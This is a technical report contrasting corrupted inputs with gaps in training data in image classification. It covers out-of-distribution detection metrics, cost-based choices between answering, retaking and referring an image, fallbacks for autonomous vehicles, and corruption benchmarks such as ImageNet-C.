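# Corrupted Inputs and Incomplete Training Data: Two Kinds of Distribution Shift in Image Classification

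## The two situations and how they differ

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Its developers start with a training set of images that people have labelled, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. The developers then test the classifier on labelled images that they kept out of training. If it does well, they deploy it to classify images that nobody has labelled.

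Some of those images will be unlike anything in the training set, for two different reasons. The image may be a poor picture of something ordinary, such as a dog photographed through a dirty lens, or a good picture of something the training set lacked, such as a fox when the classifier's only labels are "cat" and "dog". Engineers often call both "out-of-distribution" and build a single detector for them.

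A well-known example of a gap in the training data comes from Google's *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which examined what a classifier had learned about each of its classes. The researchers started with an image of random noise and changed it little by little to raise the network's output for one class, while keeping the pixel statistics close to those of natural photographs. For "dumbbell", this produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network may never have been given a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The generated images don't confirm this, because they show what raises the output, not how the network classifies a photograph of a bare dumbbell. But if metal and arm always appear together in training, nothing in the training set determines which of the two makes the object a dumbbell.

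*If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020), part of a series of forum posts, illustrates the basic logic with an agent in a maze. In training, every episode ended when the agent reached a red door, which was the only red thing around. The agent then enters a maze where the door is blue and the only red thing is a window. "Reach a door" and "reach a red object" fit the training record equally well, but they now lead the agent to different objects. Armstrong splits the dumbbell category in the same way, into "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms", so that an image could match one and not the other. He contrasts such unexpected features with deliberate attacks called adversarial examples, in which an attacker adds slight, carefully chosen noise to an image of a panda and the classifier outputs "gibbon". The contrast between ordinary image damage and an incomplete training set is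 different and needs its own definitions.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Images come from some process, such as one hospital's camera or a web crawl, that makes certain images likely and others rare. The process behind the training images is the training distribution, written $p$ below. An image is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Learning theory usually assumes that training and deployment share a distribution. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that this assumption rarely holds, giving the examples of a self-driving car that meets new driving conditions and a medical classifier that moves to a hospital with different patients and protocols.

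A detector computes a detector score for each image, which should rise as images get more unusual. An operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every image that scores above it. Many detectors take their score from the classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes the practice as training a classifier on in-distribution images and then examining its uncertainty, logits or features. Logits are the classifier's raw outputs, one per class, which it then turns into probabilities. Features are the vector of internal activations from which it computes the logits.

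Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also cause more OOD images to be missed. Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 catches both OOD images but raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.45 avoids the false alarm but misses one OOD image. No threshold classifies all five images correctly, because the scores of the two groups overlap.

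AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score $s$ than a random in-distribution one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big),$$

where a tie counts as half. The five images above make six pairs, and the OOD image scores higher in five of them, which gives 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

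An AUROC is always measured on a particular pair of image collections. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, cites a detector that scores over 0.995 when the in-distribution images are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the OOD images are SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, where the classes differ but the photographs look much alike, the AUROC is around 0.96. Every image from outside the training distribution counts as OOD, so there is no limit to the collections one could try.

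A flag also doesn't establish whether the classifier's answer was wrong. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores a detector twice, once on OOD detection and once on its effect on the whole system. Flagging an in-distribution image counts as a false alarm on the first score. If the classifier had mislabelled that image, though, the flag stopped an error and counts as a success on the second.

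### Input corruption

Take an image $x$ from the training distribution, with label $y(x)$. Input corruption turns it into

$$x' = c(x, e), \qquad y(x') = y(x).$$

Here $c$ is the kind of damage and $e$ represents its random details. For simple sensor noise, $c$ adds a random number to every pixel, giving $x' = x + \sigma e$, where $\sigma$ sets the noise strength. For motion blur, $c$ averages each pixel with its neighbours along a line, and $e$ determines the line's length and angle. Both kinds of damage make the picture worse, but it still shows a dog.

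The condition on the label is the most important part of this definition. It means that the image has a right answer, that this answer is one of the classifier's classes, and that anyone with the undamaged image could check it. Adversarial noise also fits the formula, but an attacker chooses $e$ instead of leaving it to chance.

### Missing structure

An incomplete training set is a fact about a whole population of images, so its definition concerns distributions and not a single picture. Let deployment follow

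$$p_{\text{deploy}} = (1 - w)\,p + w\,q.$$

The component $q$ produces images with some structure that has zero probability under $p$, and $w$ is the share of deployment images that come from $q$. With $w = 0.02$, about 200 of every 10,000 deployment images come from $q$. The other 9,800 are ordinary, so a classifier can fail on every image from $q$ and still have high average accuracy.

"No weight at all" is an idealisation. More often, a training set is a subset of what the world contains and has few examples of rare conditions, which Ferreira and colleagues call "data incompleteness". A structure that appears on average once in 10,000 images under $p$ will be absent from a training set of 10,000 images about 37% of the time. The effect on the classifier is the same whether the structure was impossible under $p$ or missing by chance, so the practical test is whether the training set has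 any example of it.

What goes missing can be a class, a part or object within a class, or a combination.

A new class is the clearest case. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs, where neither label is correct. Whether something counts as a new class depends on the labels, though. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate their category of "novel classes" with a type of dog missing from the training data. That dog is a new class if the labels are breeds, but if the label is just "dog", it is an unfamiliar subtype of a known class and still has a correct label.

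A new part or object can also appear inside a known class. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the training images showed dogs in front of grass. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives a subtler example, in which a classifier trained on forks with three to five tines is shown a fork with two or six. The new fork's materials, overall shape and lighting are familiar, and only its number of tines falls outside the training data. But the number of tines is part of what defines a fork, so people might also hesitate over the label. Missing training data can therefore reveal that the class itself is not clearly defined.

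With a new combination, every ingredient is familiar and only the way they go together is new. The bare dumbbell belongs here: metal with knobs occurred in training, and so did pictures without arms, but never both at once. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman built such a gap on purpose. They recreated an old and apocryphal story about a tank detector by collecting pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and then fine-tuned an existing image model on them. Presence of a tank and brightness of the day make four combinations, and the training set filled two:

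| | Bright day | Dark day |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | in the training set | missing |
| Forest without a tank | missing | in the training set |

A detector of tanks and a detector of sunshine would both classify these data perfectly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a toy case with the same structure. Every smiling face carries the word "happy" and every unsmiling face the word "sad", until a system that can edit the text puts "happy" on unsmiling faces.

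Missing combinations are probably the hardest gap to close by collecting more data, because there are so many of them. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 combinations, and any training set that a team could afford to label will have no images of most of them. Many of these combinations will never appear in deployment, and a classifier that relies on the right features will handle many of the others. But a team can't tell from training accuracy which features the classifier relies on.

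### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The literature usually divides the field along another line. Write $p(x)$ for the distribution of images and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of each label given an image. Tamang and colleagues define covariate shift as

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

The images change and the correct label for a given image does not. Semantic shift, in their definition, is any case where the relation between image and label changes:

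$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

In image classification, incomplete training data mostly means that deployment includes classes missing from the training set, and this report uses the term in that narrower sense.

Corruption is a covariate shift because it leaves the label unchanged. Missing structure can be a semantic shift, but much of it also leaves the label unchanged and is therefore a covariate shift too.

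| Image in deployment | Situation | Standard name |
|---|---|---|
| A dog under sensor noise | input corruption | covariate shift |
| A dog in a raincoat | missing structure (new object) | covariate shift |
| A dumbbell with no arm | missing structure (new combination) | covariate shift |
| A skin lesion with pen ink beside it | missing structure (new object or combination) | covariate shift |
| A fox, for a cat-and-dog classifier | missing structure (new class) | semantic shift |

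The skin lesion case has the most at stake. Doctors often draw purple marks on the skin next to a suspicious lesion. The ink does not change whether the lesion is cancerous, so the correct label stays the same. Yet AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* recounts work by Winkler and colleagues in 2019 on a commercial skin-cancer classifier whose output depended heavily on whether the marks were there. Ink is a new object if the training set contains none. If the training set shows ink only beside malignant lesions, it lacks the combination of ink and a harmless mole. A detector that looks only for new classes is not designed to catch either case.

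In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) criticise treating any other dataset as OOD, and argue that the cases of practical interest are those where the difference is semantic for a specified context. Their criticism of benchmarks seems right, since few people need to tell house numbers from frogs. But their rule for what to detect is too narrow for a skin clinic, where ink marks don't change the diagnosis but can change the classifier's output.

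Other taxonomies also depend on the label. Mukhoti and colleagues sort OOD images by appearance and meaning. "Shifted" images look different from the training images but belong to a training class, "Near OoD" images look similar but belong to no training class, and "Far OoD" images look different and belong to no training class. A dog in a raincoat and a dog in a very noisy image would both count as Shifted. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal divide the term into transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and warn that people who use it loosely may believe they have solved more than they have. Of these, transformed distributions are closest to input corruption.

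If $p$ gives no weight to dogs in raincoats, the training data supply no value for $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)$ at such an image. The claim that it equals $p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$ rests on what people know about dogs and raincoats. People need this kind of knowledge to decide whether a new structure is a covariate or a semantic shift, because they can't determine it from the training set alone.

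### Where the information went missing

Corruption takes information out of the image. One can put this precisely with mutual information, $I(Y; X)$, which measures how much an image $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about its label $Y$. As long as the damage does not itself depend on the label,

$$I(Y; X') \leq I(Y; X).$$

Noise or blur can lower this quantity but cannot raise it. The information lost from the image was present in the scene, and a cleaner photograph of the same scene would contain it.

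With missing structure, the image itself may be flawless. Let $g_1$ be the rule "metal with knobs is a dumbbell" and $g_2$ the rule "metal with knobs plus an arm is a dumbbell". If every dumbbell in the training set has an arm attached, then $g_1(x) = g_2(x)$ for every training image, and both rules make the same number of training errors. They disagree on a bare dumbbell $x^*$. A sharper photograph of $x^*$ would not break the tie, because the image already contains all the information needed to apply both rules. Breaking it would take a labelled image of this kind, which the training set lacks. The learning algorithm's inductive bias, rather than the data, therefore determines which rule it learns, and that rule may well be the right one.

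Some distortions don't fit this contrast neatly. Turning a photograph upside down or inverting its colours loses no information, since anyone can reverse the change exactly, but a classifier may still fail on the result. Likewise, people easily recognise the panda with adversarial noise, but a classifier may not. These cases count as corruption by the definition above, because the image changed and its label did not. But the classifier's difficulty with them is more like its difficulty with missing structure, because the image contains all the information required to classify it, in a form that training never covered.

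### Cases on the border

Fog that is absent from the training set is both a corruption of the input and a gap in the training data. It lowers contrast and hides distant objects, so it removes information and can be written as $c(x, e)$, where $e$ is the density of the fog. It is also part of the scene, and foggy images have no weight under $p$, so they can equally be described by a distribution $q$. Thin fog removes little information, so most of the problem is the gap in the training set. When thick fog hides a pedestrian completely, the pixels no longer contain her, and adding foggy images to the training set would not recover the lost information.

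Pen ink is another difficult case, because the algebra allows $c$ to be "draw a purple line beside the lesion". The formulas therefore need a convention that corruption affects how the camera records and transmits a scene, while missing structure concerns what the scene contains. Under this convention, ink counts as missing structure and sensor noise as corruption. Fog could fit either category, so a team building a detector for outdoor cameras has to choose one and use it consistently.

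Noise can be so heavy that the image carries no information about the label, so that $I(Y; X') = 0$. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary noise and call it an anomaly. Their examples include an entirely black image, and they observe that any answer the classifier gives can be wrong. If the camera was pointed at a dog, the correct label is still "dog", and $y(x') = y(x)$ still assigns it to the image, but neither a person nor a program could recover that label from the image. Only in this extreme case does corruption, like incomplete training data, leave the classifier without a right answer that it could find.

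Sometimes the people who assemble the training set create the corruption problem themselves. Tamang and colleagues mention a handwriting dataset whose makers leave out characters that are too unclear. Bad handwriting is an ordinary form of corruption, but a classifier trained on this dataset is unprepared for it. Leaving out unclear characters also changes how often each character appears in the data, because some are more likely than others to be written unclearly.

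Both situations can occur in one image. A blurred photograph of a fox is $c(x, e)$ with $x$ drawn from $q$ instead of $p$. Removing the blur perfectly would give a sharp photograph of a fox, but a classifier of cats and dogs would still have no correct label for it.

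## Deciding what the system should do with each kind of input

Flagging an image is useful only if the system then handles it differently. The system has six main options, and most are better suited to one kind of shift, either corrupted inputs or incomplete training data, than to the other.

| Response | Input corruption | Missing structure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual | if tests on images with the same damage show few errors | if the label is unaffected and labelled examples show few errors; never for a new class |
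| Answer with lower confidence | if the damage hides some detail and the recipient can use a probability | rarely, because nobody knows how far to lower it |
| Request another image | if a new picture would avoid the damage | only if another angle would show more of the object |
| Refer to a person | if no better picture is available and people can still read this one | usually |
| Take a safe fallback | if there is no time for a retake or a referral | the same |
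| Store for labelling | if the same damage keeps coming back, for instance from a new camera | nearly always, alongside another response |

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) make the same point about vehicles in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*: a blurred road sign may need different handling from a type of sign missing from the training data.

Lowering the confidence works for corruption because a team can measure how far to lower it. The team can blur labelled images and count the classifier's errors. If the classifier gets 70% of the blurred images right, it can report about 70% confidence on images with that much blur. The team can't make this measurement for a structure that nobody has photographed and labelled, because it has no labelled images to test on. And if the structure is a new class, such as a fox shown to a classifier that knows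 only "cat" and "dog", any split of the probability between those two classes is wrong.

A retake replaces $c(x, e)$ with $c(x, e')$, so it helps only if the new damage $e'$ is likely to be milder than $e$. Motion blur usually differs from one picture to the next, but mud stays on the lens until someone wipes it off. A good request therefore tells the user what to change, such as holding the camera still, cleaning the lens or turning on a light. If the problem is that the training data contained no foxes, a retake doesn't help, because the new picture still shows a fox.

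Referring an input to a person relies on that person having something the classifier lacks. This is often true when the problem is missing structure, because the picture is clear and the person has seen foxes and raincoats before. When the input is corrupted, the person sees the same damaged pixels as the classifier. People may cope better than the classifier with some kinds of damage, but they can't recover detail that blur has erased.

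### Equal risk, different actions

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a referral costs 5 and a retake costs 1. The classifier has a 0.20 probability of error on a blurred image, and a retake lowers this to 0.02. It has the same 0.20 probability of error on a sharp image with missing structure, where a retake changes nothing. The expected costs are:

| Action | Blurred image | Missing structure |
|---|---|---|
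| Answer | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |
| Refer | 5 | 5 |
| Retake, then answer | 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 | 1 + 0.20 × 100 = 21 |

The best action is to retake the blurred image and refer the other one, although both are equally risky. A detector that estimated the error probability perfectly would give both the same score, so the operator wouldn't know from the score which action to take.

Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong answer, $R$ the loss from a referral, $C$ the loss from a retake, and $p$ and $p'$ the error probabilities before and after the retake. Answering is better than referral when $pL < R$, which here means $p < 0.05$. A retake is better than referral when $C + p'L < R$, which here means $p' < 0.04$. A retake that only lowered the error probability from 0.20 to 0.10 would have an expected loss of 11, so referral would be better.

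The system may not be able to tell whether the problem is blur or missing structure. Let $b$ be the probability that it is blur. Retaking the picture and then answering regardless has an expected cost of $3b + 21(1-b)$, which is below the cost of 5 for immediate referral only if $b$ is above 8/9. The system can instead check the new picture and refer it if the detector still flags it. If that check makes no mistakes, the cost is 3 for blur and 6 for missing structure, and this policy has a lower expected cost than immediate referral when $b$ is above 1/3. Retaking once and then referring any picture that is still flagged is therefore a reasonable default when retakes have a low cost, even if the diagnosis is poor.

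The best action depends on the costs. If a wrong answer cost only 10, answering on the image with missing structure would cost 2, which is less than the 5 for referral. The example also assumes that the person is always right. If people misread one blurred image in ten, referring the blurred image costs 5 + 10 = 15, which makes a retake an even better choice.

The 0.20 is the least reliable number in the example. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that even ordinary held-out test sets can't supply reliable error rates for the real world. Developers typically choose a list of classes, decide how many images they want of each, and fill these quotas from search engines or their own photographs. The usual error bars assume a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, and images chosen this way aren't one. Collecting more images the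 same way doesn't fix this. Goldman and Tsotsos allow some exceptions, such as a hospital that tests on every X-ray it took in a year, as long as its X-rays change little from year to year and the claim covers only that hospital.

This objection is serious for anyone who must prove that a system meets a strict safety target. It matters less for choosing between an answer and a referral, which depends only on whether $p$ is above 0.05. The estimate of 0.20 could be almost four times too high and referral would still be right. With missing structure, though, a team may not know $p$ even to within a factor of four.

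### How cautious to be

After splitting the dumbbell category as described earlier, Armstrong considers what the classifier should do when the two halves disagree. His example is a picture that scores high on "flexed arms" and low on "metal with knobs". If the only classes are dumbbells and spaceships, the picture is much closer to a dumbbell, so he would have the classifier answer "dumbbell" and attach a warning. If it has a "don't know" option, he would have it choose that. A classifier with many classes can get the same effect by spreading its probability evenly over all of them. If the classifier can consult people, it should ask which feature they meant.

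He contrasts this range of options with inverse reward design, a method for agents that pursue a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes). The agent treats the designer's formula as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and acts cautiously wherever other formulas that fit this evidence disagree.

A classifier that followed the same policy would answer only when every rule consistent with its training data gave the same label. It would refuse the bare dumbbell, because the rules with and without the arm disagree about it. Armstrong thinks that such extreme caution is one option among several, and that people should decide how cautious the system should be based on how dangerous its errors are. The cost example supports him, since refusing is right when an error costs 100 and wasteful when it costs 10. Refusing whenever two rules disagree is also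 impractical unless the designer limits which rules count, because some rule that fits the training data will disagree with the others about almost any new image.

Asking which feature matters also has an advantage that the cost table leaves out. The answer to "does a dumbbell need an arm?" settles every image of that kind, whereas a referral settles only one. If 200 such images arrive, referring them all costs 1,000. A question that cost 50 to prepare and answer would recover that cost after ten images, provided the developers could get the answer into the classifier, for instance by retraining it. It is difficult, though, to ask a question that a person can understand. Armstrong's proposal is a thought experiment that assumes the classifier can split "dumbbell" into parts that people would recognise, and real features may not divide so neatly.

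### Generalise or flag?

Researchers disagree about which images a detector should flag. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) take the narrowest view in *COOkeD*, arguing that a detector should look only for semantic shift. They count images with a covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them. Some of their tests therefore include corrupted photographs and pictures in unfamiliar styles among the in-distribution images, and a detector that flags these raises false alarms.

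Classifiers often still get corrupted images right, which is a good reason not to reject them all. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 images step by step. At one level of brightness, their classifier had lost about 13% of its accuracy but still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. A detector that flagged every image at that level would discard more than four correct answers for each error it stopped.

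Whether that is a bad trade depends on the costs. With the numbers above, referral is the better choice whenever the error probability exceeds 0.05, so a team could sensibly refer images that the classifier gets right four times out of five. It makes sense to train a classifier to handle blur, but the deployed classifier may not be able to do so when a blurred image arrives. The rule is also hard to follow in practice because, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves note, detectors built on standard classifiers have trouble separating unseen classes from known classes that merely look different.

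Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, reject the narrow view in an appendix. They argue that a covariate shift can hide or remove the details a diagnosis depends on, so the task no longer has a reliable answer even though the classes haven't changed. The classifier may still be very confident. In that case, they want the detector to flag the image and the system to discard the prediction. They add that medical teams often can't collect training images of every artefact, because of privacy rules and because the images are hard to acquire, so training the classifier to generalise isn't always possible.

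This seems right for thick fog and heavy noise. It also covers the dermatologist's ink, because in the same work accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on skin images with purple ink.

It is hard to decide which corrupted inputs should count as OOD. Anthony and colleagues describe covariate shifts as a continuum from harmless corruptions to ones that make the task impossible, and they accept that the boundary has no universal definition. They therefore define OOD separately for each benchmark and cite the drop in accuracy as evidence that the artefacts matter. This is sensible, but it means that their justification for what counts as OOD depends largely on the model's errors.

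Guérin and colleagues go straight to the errors. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one. They define the model's scope as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

the set of images that the classifier gets right. A perfect detector accepts everything inside this set and flags everything outside it, whatever the cause of the error. The set belongs to one particular classifier, so a team that retrains the classifier has to test the detector again.

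To test whether OOD detection is a good substitute, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector. With labelled collections, this only requires flagging every image from the OOD collection and none from the ordinary test set. They paired each of three ordinary collections with nine OOD ones and used two classifier architectures, giving 54 cases. The OOD collections contained images of new classes, brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and adversarial images.

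Even with new classes, the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, all of them on ordinary test images. It did worse on the altered and adversarial images, and there it also rejected many correct answers, which can't happen with new classes.

The number of missed errors depends heavily on the mix of images, and when new classes are rare, most errors may occur on images that look normal. In the earlier deployment of 10,000 images, 200 show a new class. If the classifier gets 5% of the other 9,800 wrong, it makes 490 ordinary errors in addition to the 200 errors on the new class. A perfect OOD detector would catch 200 of these 690 errors, or 29%.

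The choice of test also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in pairs across the 54 cases and got different results for OOD images than for errors. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training images' features and flags whatever falls outside them. It was clearly the most cautious of the six at catching errors, but not at catching OOD images.

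They also found a small improvement that takes almost no extra effort. One of their classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and these images tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. When the researchers left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and the share of its flags that were correct stayed at about 0.68.

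Anthony and colleagues object to judging a detector only by the classifier's errors, because a classifier can be right by luck. Suppose it answers "dog" for two completely black photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog. Guérin's perfect detector would have to accept the dog photograph and flag the cat photograph, although their pixels are identical. This is impossible for a real detector, and no sensible operator would want it. A better target is the probability of error given everything the system can observe, which here is one half for both photographs. The cost calculation also needs this probability.

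With that change, errors are the best standard for judging whether a detector flags the right images. A team still has to test the detector on unfamiliar images, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, and it can use only those that someone has thought to collect. The team also can't use this standard alone to decide what the system should do with a flagged image, because that depends on the cause as well as the risk.

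### Systems that cannot stop

A clinic can leave a doubtful image in a queue until a doctor has time, but a car on a motorway can't put off its response, because carrying on unchanged is also a choice. If the driver needs five seconds to take over at 110 km/h, the car travels about 150 metres first.

Hodge and colleagues write that such a system can usually respond immediately by alerting a human operator or by switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. They stress that engineers have to plan for both responses from the start, because a detector is useless if the rest of the system cannot act on its output.

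The value of a flag is then the difference between the expected loss from carrying on and the expected loss from the best alternative. Suppose again that the error probability is 0.20 and an error causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss from carrying on is 20. If easing off the accelerator adds a loss of 1 but halves the expected loss from an error, the total is 11, and the flag reduces the expected loss by 9. If the only fallback is an emergency stop with an expected loss of 30, because the cars behind may not brake in time, the car should carry on and the flag has no benefit. The detector is equally accurate in both cases. A team may therefore gain more from designing a gentler fallback than from improving the detector's score.

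False alarms also matter more here. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the detector wrongly flags one ordinary frame in 10,000, it raises about eleven false alarms an hour, though many would come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target of at most $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. If each of the eleven alarms triggered a separate fallback, fewer than about one fallback in a billion could go wrong without exceeding that target. Sudden braking is unlikely to be that safe, so a single flagged frame should trigger a mild response or none.

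The distinction between corruption and missing structure also helps decide whether a car should wait for another video frame. The next frame arrives in a thirtieth of a second, so a sign that is blurred in one frame may be sharp a moment later, and the car can often wait. An unfamiliar sign remains unfamiliar in every frame, so waiting only leaves the car less distance in which to react. Mud on the lens is corruption that persists across frames, so the car needs another camera or sensor to see past it.

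Engineers also need to know whether they ever promised that the car could handle the situation. Hodge and colleagues use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system's safety case is meant to hold. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign lies outside this domain, but a rare European sign lies inside it, even if the training set had too few examples for the classifier to learn the sign. Both signs may produce a flag, but the Chinese one suggests that the car is somewhere it shouldn't be driving itself, while the European one points to a gap in the training data that the developers should have filled.

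A flag doesn't mean that the car is in danger, either. Hodge and colleagues point out that autonomous systems can meet unknown situations and still operate safely, but they lose the assurance that the safety case provided. For example, an unusual cloud over the motorway may be unlike anything in the training set and make no difference to how the car should drive.

Some researchers are trying to widen the choice of fallbacks. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to propose fallback plans for a mobile robot while it is running. It accepts a plan as safe if the plan avoids known failure states. Proposing plans this way is useful in situations the designers didn't foresee, but the safety check may miss an important failure that isn't on the list of known ones.

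Sometimes the car has no better option than to carry on. It can still save the flagged frames for people to label after the journey.

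## Building a separate test for each kind

Choosing between an answer, a retake and a referral requires knowing how often the classifier errs on each kind of input and how often the detector flags the problem. A team can measure both rates before deployment, but it needs a separate test for each kind of input. To test corruption, it can damage ordinary test images to any degree and keep their labels. Damaging a photo of a dog cannot produce a photo of a fox, so a test for structure missing from the training data has to start with the training set.

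### Corrupting images at graded severity

The team starts by listing what can go wrong with its own camera. A fixed camera above a car park will suffer from sensor noise at night, dirt on the lens and heavy compression when the network is slow, but probably not from a shaking hand. For each kind of damage, the team writes a function $c(x, e)$ and chooses about five severities, from barely visible to almost unreadable. It then applies the function at each severity to the same held-out images and plots the classifier's accuracy and the detector's score against severity. To check that the simulated damage is realistic, the team compares it with a few real photographs taken in the dark or through a dirty lens.

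Suppose the threshold is set so that the detector flags 5% of undamaged images, and night-time noise gives these results:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 95% | 94% | 92% | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| Images flagged | 5% | 6% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 90% |

Severity 4 is the dangerous point, because the classifier gets 40% of the images wrong and the detector flags only 20%. Even if every flagged image is misclassified, at least half of the errors get through. The detector works well at severity 5, so a team that tested only the strongest noise would miss the problem.

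Two details of the set-up can distort the curve. If different images receive different kinds of damage at each severity, the curve mixes the effects of severity and kind. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) avoids this by giving each image the same kind of damage at every severity. The software that saves the damaged images may also compress them, and a detector could then respond to the compression instead of the noise. The undamaged images should therefore go through the same software.

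Published curves of the same score against severity can differ considerably. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) includes results for a simple detector that flags images when the classifier's highest class probability is low. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 56 at severity 1 to 75 at severity 5, where chance is 50 if half the images are corrupted. But *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-100, this probability stayed high for both clean and corrupted images at every severity. A team therefore can't rely on a curve measured on someone else's classifier.

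It's also unclear how far the severity scale should go. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. That makes sense for a test of accuracy, but it's better to keep these images when testing the detector, because they are the ones for which the system most needs to request a new picture.

### ImageNet-C and current models

The standard model for such a test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities each. To combine the results, they divided a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same images:

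$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

$E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. If a classifier's five error rates for fog add up to 250 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 400, the classifier's corruption error for fog is 250/400, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

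ResNet-50, a common network at the time, had an mCE of 76.7%, lower than AlexNet's, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, ResNet-50 scored 105%, meaning that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. A team that wants to know how corruption affects its classifier should look at this drop in accuracy as well as the total error.

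Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions, because a classifier can learn those kinds of damage without becoming robust to others. They supplied four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for developers to use while adjusting their models. A team building its own test can likewise reserve some kinds of damage for the final evaluation.

Large models now do much better. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several by training a simple classifier on each model's fixed features. DINOv3, which Meta trained on images without labels, scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for Google's SigLIP 2.

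But these scores may partly reflect what the models saw in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on them. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models on them. As the distortions became more severe, accuracy fell much more steeply than on ImageNet-C.

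If a camera produces only ordinary blur, it doesn't matter much whether a model handles the blur because it generalises or because it was trained on blurred images, but the difference becomes important when the camera fails in an unexpected way.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their distortions had destroyed the information in the images. They trained one large model further on distorted images, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on images cut into bent vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on images with stickers, so most of the information must have survived. Any team can use this check to find out whether a corruption has removed the evidence or only put it in an unfamiliar form. If accuracy doesn't recover, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may have failed.

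In the same work, 19 people classified distorted images after seeing each for 2.5 seconds. The best model beat the best person by a wide margin on three of the six distortions and performed about as well on the other three. Referring a corrupted image to a person may therefore be less useful than it sounds, although a doctor would have more time to look at it.

Smaller models, which a camera with little computing power is more likely to run, still perform poorly on corrupted images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes two newer collections that researchers use alongside ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C-bar adds ten corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC adds twelve that imitate real distortions in three dimensions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small models with a technique that saves computation by processing fewer pieces of the image. At the highest severity, their average accuracy was 47–51%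 on ImageNet-C-bar and 41–43% on ImageNet-3DCC. Under bit errors, a kind of data damage, it was only 16–17%.

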